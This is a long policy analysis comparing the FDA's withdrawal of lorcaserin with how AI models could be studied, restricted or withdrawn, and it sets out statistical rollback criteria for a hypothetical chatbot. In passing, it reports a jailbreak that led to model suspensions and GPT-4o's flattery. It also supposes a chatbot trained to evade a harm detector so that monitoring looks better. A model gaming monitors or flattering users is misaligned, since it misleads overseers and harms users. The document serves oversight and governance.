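The European Commission might get a safety study by negotiation. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. The offer could include a six-month holdback group, although the article does not mention studies.

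Article 93 also lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, which is the harsher step. But EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so a developer would probably argue that withdrawal needs at least as much evidence.

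Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request. The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The developer has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

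If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the July regulation allows the Commission to act faster and keep a model off the market as an interim measure. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. Without such a finding it cannot use this power, even if the risk is urgent. Eisai had broken no rule when the extra cancers came to light, and a developer that had done everything the Act requires could be in the same position.

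In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and formal powers as a fallback. Similarly, lorcaserin left the market at a regulator's request, without a hearing.

The definition of systemic risk may matter more than any of these procedures. A companion chatbot that makes people dependent may run on a fairly weak model, in which case the Commission's powers over systemic risk don't apply. Even with a leading model, the developer could argue that flattery is not specific to advanced capabilities, since much weaker models can also flatter people.

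### What the code of practice asks for after release

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Those that don't sign it have to satisfy the Commission another way. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. Independent experts drafted the code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*.

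Before release, a developer that signs the code must send the AI Office a report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions arises, or anything else "materially undermines" the explanation, the developer must reassess the risks and update the report. If it concludes that the risks are no longer acceptable, it must act, for example by withdrawing or recalling the model.

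This resembles the FDA's power to withdraw a drug that is no longer shown to be safe, except that the developer makes the first judgment.

That judgment would have mattered for the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released three months before the final code appeared. The code requires a new assessment before release if a deliberate change, including further training, materially undermines the earlier case for safety. OpenAI had changed how the model behaved, but its tests had not measured flattery. A company in OpenAI's position could sincerely conclude that nothing material had changed.

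The code also requires monitoring after release. It suggests user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, social media searches and support for outside research into a model's effects. Developers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

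The list of suggested methods doesn't include randomised comparisons of users or follow-up of people who have stopped using the product. A developer could rely entirely on complaints and logs, which are poor at revealing slow and common harms. But the list only gives examples, so a developer could add a holdback group without any change to the code.

Once a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it must report the incident by a set deadline: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to require a report. This works for a suicide after weeks of disturbing conversations, because someone can examine the transcript, but it would not have worked for lorcaserin, because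 nobody could trace a particular cancer to the drug.

The code's rules on acceptable risk are also better suited to sudden and extreme dangers. Developers must normally define risk levels by a model's capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. They may add measures of how the model tends to behave or estimates of harm. For a health risk that isn't among the dangers the code specifies, they can use other criteria if capability levels don't fit. A developer could therefore set a limit on harm among users, but the code doesn't provide one.

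### High-risk systems in the EU

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which apply to finished products based on their purpose. These rules cover uses such as screening job applicants, marking students and deciding who gets essential services, as well as AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Having many users does not by itself bring a general chatbot under these rules.

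These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Commission's timeline and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Providers will then need a system for monitoring their products in use. The amendment also revised the monitoring requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

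National authorities will do most of the enforcement. Under Article 79, an authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the others. The restriction or ban stands if neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months.

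Article 82 covers a case closer to lorcaserin's, in which a high-risk system meets every requirement and still turns out to be dangerous. The authority can then require the company to remove the risk. The Act is clearer on this point for a recruitment tool than for the general-purpose model behind it. Until December 2027, however, few requirements are in force against which an authority could judge such a tool.

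### State laws and the Federal Trade Commission

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not let anyone order a safety study or a withdrawal. It defines catastrophic risk by events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a small rise in depression across millions of users would not qualify.

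However, SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If a company promised in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions, California could fine it for failing to do so. The company could still rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a fine gives companies some reason to keep their promises vague.

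New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on disclosure and penalties and has no equivalent of a required trial. Its reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest existing power at the federal level, because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC can use such subpoenas to obtain studies a company has already done, but not to make it run new ones, although a settlement can require regular outside assessments.

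The FTC can also get a model removed. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. The case was based on what the company had told its customers, so the FTC did not have to show that the models had injured anyone.

The FTC could call a harmful model unfair only if it showed that the model causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. The FDA also weighed benefits against harms when it reviewed lorcaserin, but the FTC would bear the burden of proof. It would struggle to prove likely injury with evidence as uncertain as the lorcaserin trial's.

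### Three proposals before Congress

The three main proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced models are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

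Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The original bill set out independent audits, incident reporting and continuing risk assessments, with duties that depended on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of the first cosponsors, has since put forward a revised version that would not set binding federal safety standards, so it leaves open what evidence would justify blocking a model.

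Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to drug regulation, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Liability might encourage developers to look for harms, but it could also discourage them from running studies whose results would help someone sue.

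Other bills have made little progress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached a full House vote. In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on either proposal. A kill switch would make it easier to stop a model but would not settle when a model should be stopped.

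Some of the pressure for regulation comes from the AI industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but opposed a general pause. Most of these proposals apply before a model is released to the public.

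According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The worry is reasonable for approval before release, because a review takes a larger share of a small company's budget and can keep new rivals out. It is weaker for studies after release, because a law could require them only for models with more than, say, 100 million users. At that scale, the developer can afford a trial and even a small added risk affects many people.

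### What companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for dealing with severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the versions in force in November 2025 with the EU code. All three companies' frameworks tied safeguards mainly to what a model could do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

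In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "de-deploy" a model and replace it with a less capable one if the model proved to have crossed a capability threshold and the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, even temporary ones. This is a withdrawal criterion, but it is based on dangerous capabilities rather than injury to users, so a model that slightly worsened the mental health of millions would not have met it.

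In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. But Google DeepMind's addition concerned models powerful enough to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, which is a different problem from a friendly chatbot that some people find hard to stop using.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes newer controls at OpenAI. The company has introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A central system can stop a computing job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These controls would help OpenAI act quickly once it decides to, but they are aimed mostly at dangers that appear before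 release.

### Approval on the FDA's model

Some researchers would go further and require approval for the most advanced models. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft and partly on the FDA. A company planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would first need permission. During training, it would agree with the regulator on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue conditions for its use, including safety measures that continue after release.

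The proposal opens with a medical disaster in 1937, when an American company sold a liquid antibiotic it had tested only for flavour, appearance and smell. The drug contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before the FDA could retrieve the remaining stock. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* likens AI today to drugs in the 1930s, when testing was largely up to the company.

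One argument for requiring approval is that a developer knows far more about its model than the government or the public does, and a company that needs permission has a strong reason to share what it knows. Regulators would have few models to review because training one costs so much, and developers already follow similar steps that a regulator could check one by one.

*Certified Safe* also describes the main difficulties. A company could use an unapproved model internally. The regulator would need a complete list of safety requirements and a reliable test for each. Computing power might be a poor guide to which models are dangerous, and the process could slow down American companies.

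The need for a complete list is the most serious of these problems. The FDA left cancer off its list for the lorcaserin trial despite the rat tumours, and an AI regulator would know less about what to look for. Aircraft certification is an encouraging precedent for sudden failures, because a crash is obvious and investigators can usually find the cause. It is a weaker precedent for harms that emerge slowly and look like ordinary misfortune.

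A threshold based on computing power could also miss changes to a model already in use, because adjusting the rewards in later training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, takes far less computing power than building a model from scratch. Approval is also slow. The FDA took two and a half years to approve lorcaserin after the first application, and most AI developers would have replaced a model several times in that period.

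*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a lighter option, a confidential register run by the government. Developers would report each advanced model before release, check the entry twice a year and describe how they monitor the model in use. Businesses could use only registered models. The scheme has no licences or compulsory safety standards, so a regulator could not remove a model from the register for being harmful, but the regulator would know which models people were using and whom to ask about them.

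Lorcaserin went through a full approval process, but it still took a trial of 12,000 people to reveal a possible cancer risk. A law could let a regulator order a randomised study of any AI model with enough users and a plausible sign of harm, without requiring approval first. Of the powers below, only the FDA's clearly includes ordering a randomised study.

| Who | Can it order a study? | Can it order a withdrawal? | What evidence does it need? |
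|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, over lorcaserin | Yes, including a randomised trial | Yes, after offering a hearing | For a study, a signal of serious risk. For withdrawal, new evidence that the drug is no longer shown to be safe |
| European Commission, over models with systemic risk | It can test the model, but has no clear power to order a trial of users | It can request one and fine a developer that refuses | "Necessary and appropriate"; an apparent breach for emergency measures |
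| EU national authorities, over high-risk systems (main rules from December 2027) | They can check compliance | Yes | A breach of the Act; for systems that comply, a continuing risk lets them require its removal |
| California, under SB 53 | No | No, but it can penalise a broken promise to withdraw | A breach of the law or of the developer's own framework |
| FTC | It can demand existing documents | Possibly, through a settlement or legal action | Deception, or likely injury that benefits do not outweigh |
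| Proposed federal regulator (not law) | It could evaluate models | It could block dangerous models | Depends on the bill |

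## Setting withdrawal criteria for an AI model before release

The FDA told Eisai in advance how much extra heart risk it would accept from lorcaserin, but it appears to have set no limit for cancer risk. An AI developer can avoid this gap by writing its withdrawal criteria before release, when the results are still unknown.

Few developers have set withdrawal criteria for harms that build up slowly among users. Their safety frameworks mostly deal with dangerous capabilities. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) found no explicit triggers for serious psychological harm to vulnerable people who use a model for a long time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company that promised to take a model off the market "as a last resort" without specifying what would trigger this.

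### The parts of a criterion

A withdrawal criterion needs eight parts. The table gives an example of each for a hypothetical chatbot with 50 million weekly users, whose developer is about to release a new version.

| Part | Entry for the invented chatbot |
|---|---|
| Harm | Suicidal planning |
| Measure | Share of weekly users flagged by a fixed detector, with clinicians checking a sample without knowing the version |
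| Comparison | A holdback group on the earlier version |
| Size that matters | A rise of 2%, or 1,500 more people a week |
| Certainty | The rise is more likely than not to exceed 2% |
| Action | Rollback for all users |
| Deadline and decider | An outside panel decides within three days; if it does not, the rollback starts anyway |
| Evidence for restoring the model | A new randomised comparison rules out a rise of more than 5% |

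The list of harms should reflect who uses the product. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers test their models with a typical adult in mind. They divide users into six age groups and consider five traits, such as how easily people can stop using a product and how much damage they can do by acting on a wrong answer. They present these traits as hypotheses that still need validation. The risk that a teenager can't stop talking to a companion chatbot needs a different test from the risk that a manager approves a payment on bad advice. Williams and Scurrell want each risk to have a test, a baseline and a threshold for raising the alarm. Outsiders could then audit the share of risks that have all three.

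For some harms, one event should be enough. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* raising the alarm immediately if a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, if someone steals its weights, or if the developer loses control of it. They took the idea from international health rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

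Other events need a severity score. After a dispute over a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works for, how little effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the technique.

Common harms never fall to zero, so they need a comparison, such as the rate on the earlier version. If 0.15% of the invented chatbot's users showed signs of suicidal planning each week on that version, that would already be 75,000 people. Gomez and colleagues tested eight criteria on ten incidents and found that common harms would either trigger an alarm permanently or never trigger one. They recommend acting on an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm, much as banks act when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance.

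An average can also hide a change in one group. Williams and Scurrell want separate baselines for different ages because longer sessions might be harmless among adults but a sign of dependence among teenagers.

### Statistical significance or expected harm

The main choice is how much evidence to require before acting. Under a significance rule, the developer acts only if the 95% confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely above 1. Under an expected-harm rule, the developer acts if the harm it expects to prevent exceeds what users would lose.

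Suppose the developer compares about 300,000 users on each version for a week. The estimated ratio is 1.09, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.24, the same as in the rough calculation for cancer on lorcaserin. With 50 million people on the new version, the best estimate is 6,750 extra people affected a week (75,000 × 0.09), with a range from 3,000 fewer to 18,000 more.

Under the significance rule, the developer does nothing, because the interval includes 1. A comparison of this size would miss a true 9% rise about three times in four.

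For the expected-harm rule, the developer also has to value what users would lose. Let B be the weekly benefit of the new version over the old one, and C the one-off cost of a rollback. Both use the same unit, the harm to one affected person. If the rollback would last W weeks, until a corrected version is ready, the developer should roll back when:

75,000 × (r − 1) × W > B × W + C

Here r is the estimated ratio. Dividing by 75,000 × W gives the break-even rise, above which a rollback does more good than harm:

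break-even rise = (B + C/W) / 75,000

The answer depends heavily on B, C and W:

| Situation | B, per week | C | W | Break-even rise | Probability that the true rise is larger | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version nearly as useful | 1,500 | 0 | 8 | 2% | 85% | Roll back |
| New version much better | 15,000 | 0 | 8 | 20% | 7% | Keep |
| Costly rollback, quick fix | 1,500 | 60,000 | 8 | 12% | 34% | Keep |
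| Costly rollback, slow fix | 1,500 | 60,000 | 26 | 5% | 71% | Roll back |

The new version might be much better because it gives safer advice in medical emergencies. A rollback might be disruptive because hospitals have built services around the new version and would have to suspend them. In the two "keep" cases, the developer could still restrict the new version for users who seem most at risk.

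Under the significance rule, any rise above zero counts, but the developer has to be about 97.5% sure of it. The expected-harm rule requires a larger rise but less certainty, since it only has to be more likely than not that the rise exceeds the break-even point.

With very large samples, the significance rule can also make a developer act too readily. If 25 million people used each version for a week, a rise of 1.4%, or about 1,100 extra people, would be statistically significant. The developer would then have to roll back even if the new version prevented far more harm elsewhere.

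The expected-harm rule has the opposite weakness of reacting to noise. Even if the new version were harmless, a one-week comparison of this size would show a rise of more than 2% about 38% of the time. A developer following the rule would roll back more than a third of its harmless updates and would soon stop using the rule.

One remedy is to take account of earlier updates. Suppose the true effects of past updates on this harm varied around zero with a standard deviation of about 5%. The developer should give the new estimate a weight of 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.065²), or 0.37, where 0.065 is its standard error on the log scale. This shrinks the estimated rise from 9% to about 3.2%, or 2,400 people a week. A rollback is still right if the earlier version is nearly as useful, but not in the case with the slow fix. Because the starting assumption can change the decision, the developer should write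 it down before release.

The value of B is also open to dispute. Some people would reject any calculation in which small conveniences for millions outweigh suicidal crises for thousands. A developer that agrees with them could count only benefits of similar seriousness, such as preventing other injuries. Either way, an outside panel should decide how much benefit offsets a given harm, because the developer has a reason to overvalue its own improvements.

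### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof can matter as much as the threshold. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose a test for medical AI that makes predictions, such as diagnoses. Hospitals or developers would choose the largest acceptable fall in performance and raise the alarm only when the data showed a larger fall. In the lorcaserin heart trial, by contrast, Eisai had to rule out an increase in cardiovascular risk above the margin.

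With a margin of 10%, the two approaches lead to opposite decisions for the invented chatbot. The interval starts at 0.96, so the data do not show that the rise exceeds 10%, and the test proposed by Dolin and colleagues would raise no alarm. But the interval ends at 1.24, so the developer can't rule out a rise of more than 10%, and the chatbot would fail a test like Eisai's. A withdrawal criterion therefore has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

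Unlike the FDA, a chatbot developer could also get much better evidence within a week. It could return most people to the earlier version, ask for volunteers and randomly assign 3 million of them to each version. If the ratio stayed at 1.09, the interval would narrow to between 1.05 and 1.13. About 400 extra people would be affected that week instead of 6,750. The developer would have to tell the volunteers why it was running the test.

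### Looking at the data more than once

The developer will probably check the results every week, and using the usual 5% test each time would produce too many false alarms. A stopping boundary keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5% by setting stricter standards for the checks in advance.

Drug trials often use one of two boundaries. Stuart Pocock's 1977 boundary applies the same stricter test each time the data are checked. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 boundary is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. The table shows the estimated rise that would trigger action if each version had 300,000 users and about 900 people across both groups showed signs for the first time each week.

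| Look | Usual 5% test each time | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 14.0% | 17.5% | 35.5% |
| Week 2 | 9.7% | 12.1% | 16.4% |
| Week 3 | 7.8% | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| Week 4 | 6.8% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Week 5 | 6.0% | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| Chance of a false alarm over five looks | 14% | 5% | 5% |

If the estimate stayed at 9%, the developer would act in week 3 with the usual test and in week 4 with either boundary. Guarding against false alarms would therefore delay action by a week, during which about 6,750 more people would be affected. If the estimated rise were 20%, the developer would act in week 1 under Pocock's boundary and in week 2 under O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's boundary suits a chatbot that is easy to roll back, while O'Brien and Fleming's makes more sense when a rollback is disruptive and the developer wants to avoid reacting to a bad first week.

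Repeated looks cause even more false alarms under the expected-harm rule. Over five weekly looks, a harmless version has a 57% chance of showing a rise above 2% at least once. The developer could use a stopping boundary for early action and apply the expected-harm rule only once, on a date set before release. At a single look in week 5, a harmless version has about a 25% chance of showing a rise above 2%, and giving weight to past updates would reduce that chance further.

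### Actions, deadlines and deciders

The developer's response should depend on how serious the harm is and how easily the response can be reversed. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four steps that AI platforms can prepare: limiting how much people can use a model, suspending a customer, retiring a version and shutting down the platform. Suspending a customer works against deliberate misuse, but not against a harm spread thinly across ordinary users, because no particular customer is causing it. In that case, the developer could issue a warning, restrict the model for some users, roll it back or withdraw it completely. A rollback helps only if the earlier version is safer. If both versions cause the harm, the developer has to restrict or withdraw both.

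The developer also has to be able to carry out the chosen action. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends that if other systems come to depend on a model in a way that prevents a safe rollback, the model should do no more safety-relevant work until the developer can safely roll it back again. The scoring scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives a team the top mark only if it has tested its rollback procedure and assigned roles. Many organisations are probably not ready, since *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". It calls for exercises and standard playbooks for developers, the businesses that use their models, and regulators.

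Deadlines can be very short when computers detect the problem. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes for some safety concerns about its models' activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If the case looks like a critical security violation, staff are expected to pause the affected activity. When a harm develops slowly among users, a panel can take a few days to check the figures. The deadline needs a default action, because otherwise a committee can keep a model in use by postponing its meeting.

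A named person or body should also remain responsible after the decision. *AI Debris* (2026) proposes a formal withdrawal process in which an organisation preserves records of the system's decisions, reviews what went wrong and assigns responsibility for any remaining risk. It also recommends some legal protection for organisations that do this honestly. Without that protection, only organisations with the least to hide might take part.

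### Evidence for restoring a model

Anthropic suspended two models on 12 June 2026, after the US government imposed export controls over a reported jailbreak, and restored access on 1 July. It relied partly on its finding that weaker models could do what the jailbreak had made possible. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and government researchers tested the filter. The new filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

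In the other case, OpenAI paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

In both cases, staff had specific failures to test against. For a harm that appears only as a small difference between large groups, the developer would need a new comparison of users. To rule out a rise of more than 5% in the invented example, it would need about 5.9 million users on each version for a week, which would give a harmless revised version a 90% chance of passing. This standard is stricter than the one for a rollback because there is now specific evidence against the model, and a good result that could be due to chance in a single week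 should not be enough to bring it back.

### When the study is late or missing

These criteria are useless if the developer never runs the study. Drug companies often miss their deadlines even when the law requires a study. In April 2026, the FDA (2026) gave notice of its latest annual review of such studies. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* gives these figures for the end of September 2024:

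| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open required studies off schedule | 489 of 1,636 | 30% |
| Those required to investigate safety risks | 218 of 885 | 25% |
| Annual progress reports that never arrived that year | 101 of 750 | 13% |
| Annual progress reports that arrived late | 66 of 750 | 9% |

Nearly all the off-schedule studies were late, and four had ended early without a final report. The FDA compares each study with its original schedule, so the figures include some delays it has accepted. Of the 316 studies the FDA required in fiscal 2018, companies had completed only 35% to its satisfaction by September 2024, and 24% were late.

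A company that misses a deadline for a required safety study breaks the law unless it can show good cause, and the FDA can take enforcement action. A 2007 law also required the FDA to review the backlog of older studies every year and assign start and completion dates. Even so, about a quarter of open safety studies are behind schedule.

A year's delay matters more for an AI model, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. The criteria should therefore specify an action for each missed deadline. For the invented chatbot, the developer might have to stop adding users if the comparison has not started within two weeks of release. If the outside panel has no report after ten weeks, the developer would return everyone outside the study to the earlier version. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) similarly proposes letting an authority suspend or revoke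 a high-risk AI system's certificate if the evidence behind it proves inaccurate or incomplete.

The analysis needs its own deadline, because even when a trial finishes on time, as lorcaserin's did, a warning can come much later.

If AI rules followed the FDA's, developers could also escape any required study by replacing the model. The FDA releases companies from a study requirement when the drug leaves the market or the study is no longer feasible. Such releases accounted for 62 of the 237 requirements it closed in fiscal 2024. For AI, the study requirement should carry over to the new version unless the developer can show that it has removed the suspected cause of harm.

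### How criteria fail

A company can change a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). Previously it had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. In its policy, OpenAI also promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought OpenAI's models might already have passed that level.

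When a company changes its withdrawal threshold, the new one may be better, but outsiders can't tell whether the company learned something or changed the threshold to suit itself unless they can see the result under both. A developer could deposit its criteria with an outside body before release and apply any later changes only to new models.

Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, warned that people can game a fixed set of monitoring measures. For example, a developer could train a chatbot to steer users away from words that the detector recognises, which would reduce the share of conversations flagged without making anyone safer. A fall in flagged conversations with no matching change in complaints, surveys or hospital records would be a sign of this.

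Gomez and colleagues add that without common definitions, developers will set their own baselines. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* recommends that people independent of the system maintain the criteria and monitoring tools. If someone finds that a tool was compromised, the developer should discard every safety judgment that relied on it and repeat the assessment.

Some harms will be missing from the list, as cancer was from the lorcaserin trial's main outcomes. Even a listed harm can be missed if the severity scale doesn't fit it. When Gomez and colleagues scored a wave of sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, both reached level 3 out of 5 in several categories, but neither reached level 4, the trigger, in any category. Their scale had no way to combine scores across categories.

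A general criterion could cover some of these gaps by requiring the panel to choose a measure and a threshold within, say, two weeks of any credible sign of an unlisted serious harm, before it sees a full analysis. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block releases if testers' impressions or indirect measures raised concerns, even when A/B tests looked good. That promise covers problems noticed before release, but a developer could extend it to models already in use.

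Finally, the people who decide may profit from the product. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The executives also answer for revenue and growth, though they may still make good decisions. Repeated rejections of the group's recommendations would be a bad sign, but outsiders could see the pattern only if OpenAI published the recommendations as well as the decisions.

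Williams and Scurrell would require evaluators to be financially independent of the developer. They also want evaluators rotated and whistleblowers protected, because outside reviewers can become too close to the companies they assess. They warn that audits can become routine paperwork that does little to improve safety.

### Fixed thresholds or judgment

The lorcaserin case gives some support for using judgment in withdrawal decisions. The drug's cancer results would have passed the 40% limit used for heart risk, but the FDA also considered the rat tumours, the modest benefit and the difficulty of running another trial. A threshold written in 2012 would probably have left out at least some of these factors.

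Fixed thresholds can also exclude serious harms by accident. Gomez and colleagues point out that a cyberattack causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53.

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious harm to a person's health", but Gomez and colleagues argue that developers have no measurable definition of "serious". They prefer the approach in EU rules on computer failures at financial firms, which set several moderate thresholds, such as a disruption that affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, or that lasts over 24 hours.

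The dispute over Anthropic's models also shows the problem with deciding without agreed criteria. Anthropic acknowledged that developers had no common standard for ranking jailbreaks and that governments had none for deciding when to act. It also said the technique that led to the suspension exposed no capability unique to its most powerful models. A severity score agreed beforehand might have prevented a suspension of nearly three weeks, although the government could reasonably have wanted to act before Anthropic finished its tests.

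The strongest argument for fixed thresholds is that the FDA's judgment is a poor guide to a company's. FDA staff did not profit from lorcaserin. A developer deciding whether to withdraw its own AI model would be in the position of Eisai, which still maintained that its drug's benefits outweighed the risks. Even a regulator can set aside an inconvenient limit, as the FDA did over heart valve disease in 2012.

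A developer can combine fixed thresholds with judgment by making it easier for the outside panel to order a rollback than to stop one. If the data cross a threshold, the rollback goes ahead unless the panel publishes, before the deadline, its reasons for stopping it. If the data do not cross a threshold, the panel can still order a rollback because of other evidence, such as a cluster of hospital admissions or an earlier warning from the laboratory. This would produce some unnecessary rollbacks. They would do little harm for a hosted chatbot whose earlier version is nearly as good, but much more for a model that hospitals rely on.

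## Carrying out a withdrawal

When the FDA asked Eisai to withdraw lorcaserin in February 2020, some people had the pills at home and others were taking them in clinical trials. Eisai could stop shipping the drug, but someone still had to reach those people and tell them what to do.

### What happened to people taking lorcaserin

The FDA told doctors to stop prescribing lorcaserin, contact the patients taking it, explain the cancer finding and discuss other ways to lose weight. It told patients to stop taking the pills and hand in any leftovers at a drug take-back site. If they couldn't reach one, they were to mix the pills with something unpleasant, such as cat litter or used coffee grounds, seal the mixture in a bag and throw it away.

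The agency did not recommend special cancer screening for former patients, only the usual tests. It gave no reason, but special screening would probably have done little good, because the extra cancers were few and occurred in several organs. Doctors would have had to test many healthy people for several kinds of cancer, and false alarms lead to risky scans and biopsies.

Other trials of the drug stopped too. *Pilot study of extended-release lorcaserin for cocaine use disorder* (Santos, Ikeda and colleagues, 2021) describes a 12-week trial in San Francisco that had enrolled 22 of a planned 45 men. Two were still in treatment. The researchers told both to stop taking their pills immediately, then told all 22 whether they had received lorcaserin or a placebo and gave them the FDA's notice.

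The team also stopped enrolling people while the FDA considered whether short trials could continue under new safety rules. Twelve weeks on the drug probably carried little risk, since the difference in cancer rates had appeared only with longer use. But the commercial withdrawal had also cut off the supply for research. In May 2020, the FDA concluded that researchers would be unable to obtain lorcaserin even for short studies, and it recommended ending the trial.

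### The exception for Dravet syndrome

After the withdrawal, Eisai kept supplying lorcaserin to one small group, patients with Dravet syndrome. This severe epilepsy begins in the first year of life and affects one person in 20,000 to 40,000. Some doctors had prescribed lorcaserin for it, although the FDA had approved the drug only for weight loss. Patients, carers and doctors asked for continued access after the drug was withdrawn.

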